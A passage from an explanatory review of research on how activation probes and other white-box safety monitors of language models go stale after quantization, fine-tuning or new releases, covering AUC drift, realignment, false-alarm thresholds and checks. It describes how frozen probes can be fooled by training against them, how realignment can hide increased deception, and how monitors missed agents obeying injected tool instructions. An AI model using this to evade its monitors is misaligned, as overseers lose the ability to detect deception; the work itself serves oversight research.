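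Duan then tested twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, three of which were available only for the Qwen model. Six came from three LoRA fine-tunings of rank 16, on general instructions, on refusals and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan tested each fine-tuning once with the correction BA computed separately while the model runs and once with BA merged into the weights. The last update used the safety data for QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

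Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is a cell. The design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which 2,520 remained after excluding the missing Gemma checkpoints. Duan set three criteria before the full run. A cell was included only if the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original model, and all 2,520 met this criterion. A large drop was a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and a failure was an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

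| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, correction kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, correction merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
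| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused a large drop in only 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) and no failures, while fine-tuning caused large drops in roughly half the cells. The 2,520 cells come from 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each tested with 30 closely related probes, so they are not independent tests. The paper's margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too wide for that to matter. The gap also held at any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, with large drops in less than 7% of cells for quantization and more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

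The separate and merged versions of LoRA gave almost identical results, and nearly the same cells went wrong in both, so the damage came from the change to the weights and not from how the model was served. The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker, because the QLoRA row covers one fine-tuning, on safety data, while each LoRA row averages three, and the failure rate is the same in every row.

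### Which probes went stale

The four monitors differed almost as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUC on the original model | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, which make up a third of the cells and almost never had a large drop. Among the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells must have had one. The privacy probes had a high failure rate partly because they started from the lowest AUC, so a smaller fall took them below 0.70.

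Duan suggests two reasons for the fragility of the privacy probes. First, whether a text contains a phone number or an address is a narrow detail, and the model may represent it along directions in which its activations vary little. In the two-number example, the old probe degraded most when the other direction varied more than the one it was meant to read. Second, one of the fine-tuning datasets taught the models to handle personal information differently, which may have changed the activations the probes read. But the refusal probes were the most stable of the four even after training on refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not always make its probe stale.

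The refusal monitor's labels depend on whether a prompt is unsafe, not on whether the model refuses it. The monitor might therefore have scored well even on the checkpoint that Guo and colleagues broke, which complied with harmful requests. The labels for all four monitors depend only on the prompt, so an update cannot change them. For example, it cannot change whether a prompt contains a phone number. The benchmark can show whether a signal moved or disappeared, but it cannot include a case where the update changed the property being labeled.

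### Retraining and realignment

To find out whether fine-tuning had moved the signal or destroyed it, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the AUC that the old one had lost, so the updated models still separated the two classes almost as well as before, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used. When Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with three random seeds, the median AUC drop varied by at most 0.024. The median AUC fell by 0.082 when probes read the model's response, compared with 0.030 when they read the prompt, so the drift is not limited to the last token of the prompt.

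Training a new probe requires labelled examples, which can be expensive for a property like deception. Realignment avoids this by translating B's activations back into A's coordinates and then using the old probe:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through A and B, and record the activations at the probe's layer. This gives pairs (h₁, h₁′), (h₂, h₂′) and so on.
2. Fit a map R that takes each of B's activations as close as possible to A's activation for the same prompt, so that Rhᵢ′ ≈ hᵢ.
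3. For each new input to B, compute w·(Rh′) + b with the old w and b.

If the update were exactly h′ = Mh, the best R would be M⁻¹ and every probe score would return to its old value. The same R works for every probe at that layer, so a developer with ten probes at layer 20 has to fit it only once. Fitting R requires either A or A's stored activations on the prompts.

Duan ranked five options from least to most effort: doing nothing, realignment, rescaling the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and full retraining. Duan assigned each cell the first option that recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70. Of 216 cells in this part of the study, 105 needed no repair. Realignment was enough for the other 111, including 51 of 54 privacy cells and 9 of 54 refusal cells.

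The bar for counting a probe as repaired is low, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would pass at 0.71. The recovered values are more convincing than passing this bar. Across three fine-tuning updates, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

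Duan ran two controls to test whether any map would have done as well. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map to shuffled pairs, matching B's activation for one prompt with A's activation for another. With either control, the probes performed much worse than with no repair. The benefit therefore depended on knowing which activations belonged to the same prompt.

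These results come from two small models and light fine-tuning of a kind many developers use for customisation, and one of the four monitors is synthetic. Duan did not test a further round of reinforcement learning or a new release, and did not identify which directions moved. Duan found that the damage is partly predictable before testing the updated model, which could help a developer decide which probes to check first.

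### Probes built on angles

A developer could also try to build a probe that depends less on the model's coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For anchors with activations a₁ to a_k, the probe's i-th input is

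rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe always receives 300 numbers, however wide the model is. If an update applies the same rotation to every activation, including those of the anchors, the angles between them don't change. A global anchored probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list before computing the angles, so nobody has to guess which layer of a new model corresponds to which layer of the old one.

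They tested these probes on XSTest prompts, as Duan did, with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion weights. After refusal fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples, standard probes lost between 8.0 and 9.8 AUC points on the smaller model and between 4.8 and 8.1 on the larger one (100 points equal an AUC of 1). Global anchored probes lost between 3.3 and 4.2 points on the smaller model and at most 1.2 on the larger. Quantization alone changed the average on the larger model by less than half a point, but it lowered the AUC of standard probes on the smaller model by up to 3.6 points, mostly at one layer.

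However, the angles may not be the main reason for the improvement. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with the anchors' old activations, so a rotation would not have cancelled out. When they ran the anchors through the updated model, as the argument about angles requires, the global probes did about as well or worse. On the smaller model, after QLoRA on 512 examples, their loss rose from 3.3 to 5.8 points. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time helped on the smaller model but were mostly worse than standard probes on the larger one, where one of them lost 13.0 points. The global probe reads six layers and the standard probes here read one each, so some of the gain may come from combining layers.

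The standard probes did much worse here than Duan's refusal probes, which were also trained on XSTest. In Duan's repair experiment, the median refusal probe lost only 0.1 to 1.0 points after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data differed, and Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few badly affected layers can pull down. Their results also do not support the idea that QLoRA is especially harmful. On the larger model, QLoRA did less damage than LoRA with 256 examples and about the same with 512. A developer should therefore not assume that the 8% figure for refusal probes or the 54% figure for QLoRA applies to other models.

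Anchors are more useful for a new release with a fresh pretraining run, where the old and new activations share no coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same width, so a standard probe from one can run on the other, but it does no better than chance on the main tasks. Bakker and Louizos trained global anchored probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others, choosing the source model without any labels from the target model. On average, these probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target model. On one set of prompts, a transferred probe detected unsafe answers with an AUC of 86.4, compared with 94.9 for a probe trained on the target model.

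Some probes failed when transferred to another model. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 52.4 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 78.7. The new model contained the information, but the old probe's decision rule did not detect it. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model, so a successful transfer for one property does not guarantee success for another. The researchers could not predict such failures, and only labelled examples from the new model would reveal them.

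### Signals that disappear

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports cases where even a new probe failed, unlike in the failures described so far. It also reports drift like Duan's, but more severe. Probes on a model that was still training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. Dingeto tried to repair nine failed probes, some from an earlier stage of the same model and some from a separately trained copy. A map fitted without labels to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored all nine. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest took a change along 16 to 64 directions that also stretched or squeezed the activations. The models were very small, and the largest one that Dingeto trained had 160 million weights.

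One loss came from an attempt to make a model easier to explain. A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Dingeto trained the subject model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. At every strength of this training, the activations lost information that probes had been able to read, and newly trained probes failed too. The model predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss.

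Another example comes from ordinary training. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with extra classifiers that rewarded it for keeping certain facts readable, such as whether a particular word had appeared shortly before. New probes could then read those facts with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with about 0.77 to 0.80 in a model without the extra training. Dingeto then removed the classifiers and continued with normal language training, fitting new probes at each stage. The AUC fell to 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and to 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000, barely above the model without the extra training. The results were similar whether or not the new text resembled the old. Bringing the classifiers back on every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90.

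This suggests a distinction that Duan's benchmark could not test. If a model needs to recognise harmful requests to do its job, an update is more likely to move that signal than to remove it. If a signal is readable only because training rewarded its readability, a later update without that reward can erase it, and no realignment could then recover it. A developer who trains a model to keep its goals readable, for example, would have to continue that training through every later update.

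If a linear probe fails after an update, the property may still be readable at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A developer whose monitor is a linear probe at one layer has lost that monitor either way, but would need a wider search to claim that the model no longer represents the property.

### When the model itself has changed

A probe's scores can also change because the model has changed and the probe correctly detects the change. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about an invented AI company and its products. Researchers use this technique to deliberately give a model a false belief or a hidden behaviour. As a side effect, the models became more likely to treat other fictional things as real. The unmodified Qwen3-14B gave a 1% probability to "real" when asked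 whether Harry Potter was real or fictional. After the fine-tuning, the average probability was 55%.

Nutter and colleagues trained linear probes on the unmodified model to separate true statements from false ones, using 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned models. The probes still worked on this kind of statement, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 across four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. But on statements about whether people, places and companies exist, the AUC for telling real ones from unreal ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. If the update had only moved the truth signal, the probes should have failed on both kinds of statement. The model had more likely become less sure which things are real, as its own answers indicated.

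The probes also drifted somewhat, because their AUC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the researchers put the factual statements in chat format. The probe scores of real things fell, whereas the model's answers treated invented things as more credible than before. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same fine-tuning narrowed the average gap between the probe scores of real and made-up things from 28.6 points to 11.1. The AUC for telling them apart fell only from 84 to 82, so a developer who tracked only the AUC would have missed the change.

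Training can also lower a probe's score without improving the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the training signal. With a linear probe, the quickest way to lower the score is to move the activation against the probe's weight vector w. A shift of −cw lowers the score by c‖w‖² and need not affect anything else the model does. Something close to this happened with frozen probes. Activations crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the probes were refitted after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. In both the harmfulness and the honesty experiments, a new probe trained after the model had been trained against refitted probes detected the property about as well as a probe on the original model.

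A behavioural check can miss an improvement if it measures the wrong behaviour. The improved models rarely refused harmful requests and more often interpreted them as harmless ones. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a very tasty dish can be called a "bomb". A test that counted refusals would have recorded little improvement.

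Realignment can hide a real change in the property a probe measures. Suppose the engineers' corrections made B slightly more deceptive on every prompt, and this shifts its activations by cw, along the probe's direction w. The frozen probe's scores correctly rise by c‖w‖². But if the developer fits a map from B's activations to A's on the same prompts, and the map allows a constant shift, the best fit subtracts cw. The scores return to their old values, and the probe no longer detects the increase in deception. Realignment assumes that A and B should have the same activations for the same prompt, which is reasonable when the probe detects whether a prompt contains a phone number but unsafe when it detects whether the model is lying.

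### Telling the three cases apart

A developer who sees a probe's performance fall after an update first needs labels that are correct for B. Labels for a property of the prompt carry over from A, but labels for a property of the model do not, because B may behave differently on the same prompt. Suppose A lied in answer to 100 prompts and told the truth in answer to another 100, while B lies only in answer to 60 of the first group. A developer who kept A's labels would mistake this improvement in the model for a fault in the probe. Even a probe that detects every lie by B would have an AUC of only 0.8 against those labels, since it would score the 40 newly honest answers no higher than the 100 that were already honest.

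With correct labels, three measurements usually separate the cases.

| | Old probe on B | New probe trained on B | Independent check of B's behaviour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal moved | Separates labelled cases worse | Works about as well as the old probe did on A | Unchanged | Retrain the probe, or realign it if the property belongs to the prompt |
| The signal is gone | Separates labelled cases worse | Also fails, at other layers too | May be unchanged | Stop using the probe and find other evidence for the claim |
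| The model changed | Still separates known cases, but its scores on B's own behaviour have shifted | Agrees with the old probe | Changed in the same direction | Keep the probe and revise the claim about the model |

The known cases matter most for the last row. They should be examples whose answers the update cannot have changed, like the factual statements Nutter and colleagues used. For a deception probe, the developer could run B over a fixed set of old honest and deceptive transcripts, without letting B write anything new. If the probe still separates those transcripts but flags more of B's own answers than it did of A's, the change is probably in B. If it no longer separates them, the developer cannot interpret its scores on B's own answers.

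An update can also do more than one of these things at once. In Qwen3-14B, the beliefs changed and the probe drifted a little. When both happen, the developer should refit the probe on labelled cases before checking whether the model has changed. Realignment alone could hide the change.

The main difficulty in rechecking the developer's claim that A pursues no concealed goals is finding labelled examples. Researchers can instruct B to lie, or train copies of it to misbehave, and check whether the probe detects those cases. If it does, it still works on the kinds of deception researchers thought to create. If the update taught B a new kind of deception, neither the old probe nor a new one trained on the same examples has been tested on it.

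## Same accuracy, different alarm rate

The developer set the deception probe's threshold, T, so that 1% of harmless conversations on checkpoint A would score T or higher. AUC does not depend on T, so after an update the probe can rank cases as well as before and still raise several times as many alarms, or almost none.

### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose the probe's scores on harmless conversations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on deceptive conversations are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The developer sets T at 2.33 so that 1% of harmless conversations score above it.

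An update then adds 0.5 to every score. T is now 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 3.4% of harmless conversations reach it. Out of 10,000 harmless conversations, the probe flags 340 instead of 100. The deceptive conversations' scores also rise by 0.5, so the ranking of conversations and the AUC are unchanged.

| Change to every score | False-alarm rate | Deceptive conversations caught | AUC |
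|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.98 |

A downward shift is harder to notice. Staff see three-quarters of the false alarms disappear, which looks like an improvement, but the probe also misses many more of the conversations it was built to catch.

The stricter the threshold, the more an upward shift in scores multiplies the false-alarm rate. The same shift multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8. A monitor that processes millions of messages a day needs one of the lower rates.

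A threshold can also miss its target without any update. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. One had an AUC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Two others, with thresholds set for 10%, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. Still, before blaming the update for a wrong alarm rate on B, a developer should measure the rate on A using harmless conversations that weren't used to set T.

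### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much real updates change the alarm rate. For each of 16 pairs of public checkpoints, all with at most 9 billion weights, they trained linear probes on the older checkpoint to detect harmful prompts. They set the threshold T to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer checkpoint. They used two pairs twice, with different sets of prompts, which made 18 cells. Each cell's result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing T and one for testing it.

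They say that a probe "fails closed" if its false-alarm rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. Some of the results, including the largest change in each direction:

| Update | False-alarm rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
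| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of post-training | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

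A base model has only been pretrained, and an instruct model is the chat assistant its developer makes from it. In the worst case, the Mistral update in the top row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from each random division.) That probe's AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any cell. Duan's criteria for a stale probe use only AUC and flagged none of the 18.

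All ten probes that failed closed caught more harmful prompts than before, so their users would get more false alarms but not more missed harm. The Mistral-7B-Instruct probe that failed open caught half as many as before. AUC fell by about half a point in both Mistral updates, so a developer could not have used it to tell which of these opposite failures had occurred.

As in the normal example, rates moved less with a looser target. With T set for 5% false alarms, five cells failed closed and one failed open. The five cells that dropped out had been near the cut-off. Their rates rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.6 to 1.8 at the 5% target.

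Like AUC, the overall similarity of the two models' internals did not reveal the change in the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim computed a standard similarity score at every layer for the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The score never fell below 0.993, where 1 means that both models arrange the same inputs identically, yet the false-alarm rate tripled.

The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA, using either general instructions from Alpaca or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be harmless. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. The safety training appears to have moved harmless prompts towards the side of the boundary that the probe labels harmful. This suggests that training meant to make a model safer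 doesn't reduce the need to re-check its safety monitor. The shortest runs did the most damage, although the researchers had predicted that longer training would do at least as much. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact multiples could change with another random seed.

### Two verdicts on the same update

Evaluating a probe only by AUC can therefore miss a failed threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruct model and a distilled model made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos concludes that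 such probes can be reused within these model families.

One of the updates was from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruct version, which Shire and Kim also tested. Their probe's AUC rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.921, while its false-alarm rate roughly doubled. The two studies used different prompts and layers, but their results are compatible. The probe could still rank prompts after the update, but the old threshold no longer gave the same false-alarm rate.

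Tsatsos did not set thresholds for a target rate, so the study cannot show how far a deployed threshold would have drifted. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are not. Anyone deploying them would have had to choose a stricter threshold, and an update could then change the alarm rate at that threshold.

AUC can also understate damage at the low false-alarm rates that monitors use. Across the cells in Duan's benchmark, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUC, but the share of positive cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

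### The two-moment model

Every harmless prompt's score moves by a different amount in a real update, but Shire and Kim found that two numbers describe most of the effect on the alarm rate. These are the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, the two "moments" of the model's name. If they are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the two-moment model turns each old score x into

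x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach T. It moves and stretches the old distribution of scores and keeps its shape. In the normal example, a shift of 0.5 alone raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%, and a 20% wider spread alone raises it to 2.6%. Together they raise it to 6.4%, because they push the same upper tail towards T.

Shire and Kim tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. Its estimate of the change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for estimates based on the shift alone. Many of the rates had barely changed, which makes a close estimate easy. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model's estimate was that close in 77.3%, compared with 40.9% for the shift alone.

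The model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose alarm rate it reproduces. The estimated-rate check applies the same idea as a test that a developer can run after an update, before new conversations arrive:

1. Keep the harmless prompts that set T, along with their old scores.
2. Run them through the updated model and score them with the old probe.
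3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the old scores and of the new ones.
4. Treat both sets as normal distributions, and work out the share of each that lies above T.
5. Raise a warning if the new share is at least double the old one, or at most half of it.

The estimated-rate check needs no harmful prompts or new labels. Shire and Kim compared it with an AUC rule based on Duan's criteria, using 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase of their study. On average, about 103 combinations were damaged, meaning that the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved. The AUC rule caught two of them, or 1.9%. The estimated-rate check caught 91.8% and correctly cleared 89.8% of the undamaged combinations. It did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, where few layers were damaged and it caught about a third of them.

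Counting how many stored prompts now reach T did about as well, catching 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the rest. A count from 1,000 prompts is noisy, since only about ten should reach T and chance moves that number by about three either way. The estimated-rate check reduces the noise by using all 1,000 scores, but it relies on a normal curve fitting the upper tail well. A more general test for whether the old and new scores have the same distribution caught 96.6% of the damaged cases but raised a warning for almost half of the undamaged ones. Updates often change the distribution of scores without changing how many reach T.

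### Registered predictions and the two phases

Shire and Kim label each result as registered or descriptive. They registered predictions as dated entries in their own code repository, not a public registry, so outsiders have to ask for the server log to confirm the dates. Of 107 registered predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, and 14 had other outcomes, such as being withdrawn before the test. The paper reports the failures, most of which came from expecting a larger effect than the data showed.

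The researchers registered their predictions about the two-moment model's accuracy on the 63 cases before any evaluation scores for those updates existed, and the predictions held. The evidence that thresholds fail is descriptive, including the count of 11 failures in 18 cells, the rise to 15.12% and the comparison between the AUC rule and the estimated-rate check. The researchers chose the doubling and halving cut-offs after seeing the first scores, and sorted the 18 cells after seeing all the scores. This timing matters little for a 15-fold rise, but more for the borderline cells. In four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range across the random divisions of the prompts extended below a doubling.

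The study ran in two phases, with very different results. In the first, eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second, two of nine failed closed and one failed open. It is tempting to conclude that turning a base model into an assistant disturbs thresholds more than updating an existing assistant. But the phases differed in other ways too:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from base to instruct, one between base models | Four new releases of instruct models, five steps of post-training |
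| Choice of updates | No written rule survives | A rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed |
| Input to the models | Plain text | Usually the model's own chat format |
| Activations averaged over | All tokens | The user's message only |
| Prompts | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix only |

Any of these could account for some of the gap. The choice of tokens can reverse a result. When the researchers read only the last token of the input in the second phase, none of the nine cells failed closed and three failed open. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to its 3.1 successor, the rate went from 2.25 times as high to half as high. Some probes in that variant also used different layers, so the token choice may not be the only cause.

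Some updates also changed the input. The Llama 3.1 release adds a default system block that its predecessor lacked, so the drift combines the effects of new weights and a new prompt. A developer would need to test the weights and the prompt separately to learn which one changed the alarm rate.

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, public since October 2026, that gives some support to the idea that the kind of update matters. Its researchers trained safety probes on base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then applied each probe to the other checkpoints with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. As in the other study, the probes' rankings held up but the threshold drifted. It moved less when the update was to a post-trained checkpoint than when it was to a base model. The submission adds a second set of models and a different target rate, but it is still under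 review.

### Re-setting the threshold

When only the threshold has failed, the developer can keep the probe and choose a new T by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scoring them with the old probe and setting T so that 1% of them reach it. In the nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It takes one pass over about 1,000 prompts and requires the prompts themselves, because their scores from the old model can't be used to set a threshold for the new one.

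The new threshold corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't always preserve the detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 39.6%, and 62.6% in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. In the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. A safety case that relies on the probe's detection rate needs labelled harmful prompts to confirm that rate.

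The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. In the OLMo and Apertus submission, re-setting the threshold on harmless inputs from another source left the false-alarm rate off target. Even prompts from the right source can miss a rise in false alarms on one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate on general harmless prompts rose by 17%, well within the tolerance, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones, 2.2 times as often as before. A developer whose users often ask about medicines or security software would want similar prompts in the stored set.

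A small set gives an unreliable threshold. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers re-set the threshold of a probe on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B using 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target. On other harmless prompts the rate came out between 4% and 9%. Gao gives a minimum for a developer who wants confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is no higher than α:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

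For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, n is 59 independent harmless cases. For a 1% limit, n is 299, and T must then be the highest of the 299 scores, with only scores above T raising an alarm. With 1,000 cases, the same method sets T at the fifth-highest score. Setting T near the tenth-highest, as in the repair above, targets 1% on average but leaves a substantial chance that the true rate is higher. The higher threshold gives more assurance but reduces detection somewhat.

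All of this assumes that the update and the stored prompts are honest, since whoever controls either one can defeat such checks.

### Why realignment can leave the alarm rate wrong

A new threshold may still be needed after realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones. If the map were perfect, every score would return to its old value and T would work as before. But the fit minimises the average error over thousands of activation numbers and all the prompts, while the alarm rate depends on the top 1% of harmless scores along one direction, so small errors in those scores can change it. In the normal example, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.7% if realigned scores sit 0.2 standard deviations too high, and falls to 0.5% if they have the right average but a 10% narrower spread. Neither error would show in the AUC if the harmful scores changed in the same way.

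Shire and Kim fitted maps on the stored harmless prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. They tested 27 updates in three groups of nine, two from the phases above and one of LoRA fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 updates with a flexible map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and shifts. The researchers had expected the flexible map to narrow the spread of scores, but one of their predictions about the size of this effect failed, so the cause of the error is not settled.

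This is consistent with Duan's finding that realignment repaired every stale probe, because Duan judged repairs by AUC. Duan also listed rescaling the scores as a possible repair and found that no probe needed it. But rescaling that keeps the scores in order cannot change the AUC, so AUC could not have shown whether a probe needed it. A developer who realigns a probe should still count its false alarms on harmless prompts, and may have to set T again afterwards.

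### Testing the quantity in the claim

The developer's safety case compares the probe's 22 alarms in 2,000 test conversations with the 20 expected by chance, rather than citing an AUC. That comparison is valid only if the 1% false-alarm rate is right. Suppose the old probe, with its old threshold, flags 70 of 2,000 such conversations on B. If the rate is still 1%, about 50 of those alarms need an explanation, and B may be deceiving its users. If the rate has drifted to 3.4%, the developer should expect 68 false alarms, and there is little to explain. If the scores have drifted down instead, to a rate of 0.24%, the developer should expect only about five, so a count of 22 would look reassuring even though about 17 alarms were unexplained.

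The claim determines what the developer must measure again on B.

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement on B | Cases it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The probe can tell deceptive answers from honest ones | AUC | Labelled deceptive and honest answers |
| The probe flags 1% of harmless conversations | Share of harmless conversations that reach T | Harmless conversations like those in use |
| The probe catches most deceptive answers | Share of deceptive answers that reach T | Labelled deceptive answers |
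| Staff can review every alarm | Alarms per completed task, at T | Whole tasks, with every reading the probe takes |

The last row can fail even when the rate per conversation turn is right. Gao notes that if a probe reads a harmless task n times and each reading has an independent false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten readings, that chance is 9.6% when p is 1%, and 29% if an update raises p to 3.4%. Readings within one task are rarely independent, so the real figure may be lower, and only a test on whole tasks can measure it. If the engineers now leave B to work through long jobs, a threshold the developer re-set on short conversations could still stop a large share of harmless work.

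## Features and circuits after an update

After an update, researchers who have labelled a feature or mapped a circuit have to check that it still exists and still means the same thing.

Suppose the developer had also trained a sparse autoencoder on checkpoint A, and its staff had labelled feature 4,112 "withholding information from the user". Using that feature to monitor B, as in one of Anthropic's sketches, raises three questions:

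1. Does A's dictionary still reconstruct the activations accurately?
2. Does feature 4,112 still fire on the same text?
3. Does the feature still have the same effect on behaviour?

A yes to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. Reconstruction accuracy is an average over a lot of text. If feature 4,112 is active on one token in 10,000, the dictionary could miss it completely on B and still reconstruct the other 9,999 tokens as well as before.

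In a common type of sparse autoencoder, feature i fires only if its score eᵢ·h + cᵢ reaches a cut-off, and is otherwise set to zero. Here h is the model's activation vector and eᵢ is a learned list of coefficients. Each feature therefore contains a linear probe with its own threshold, so the drift that makes a probe stale can also stop a feature from firing or make it fire too often.

A feature's effect depends on later layers, so after an update it could fire as before but no longer affect the model's behavior, as happened with the refusal signal in the checkpoint that Guo and colleagues broke.

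### Reusing the old dictionary

In 2024 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained dictionaries on base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat models made from those base models. This worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. Even the successful dictionaries did badly on the few tokens with unusually large activations. After brief further training on the chat model's activations, the Mistral dictionary was about as good as one trained on the chat model from scratch. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries trained mostly on the base versions of Gemma 2, and researchers have also used them on the chat versions.

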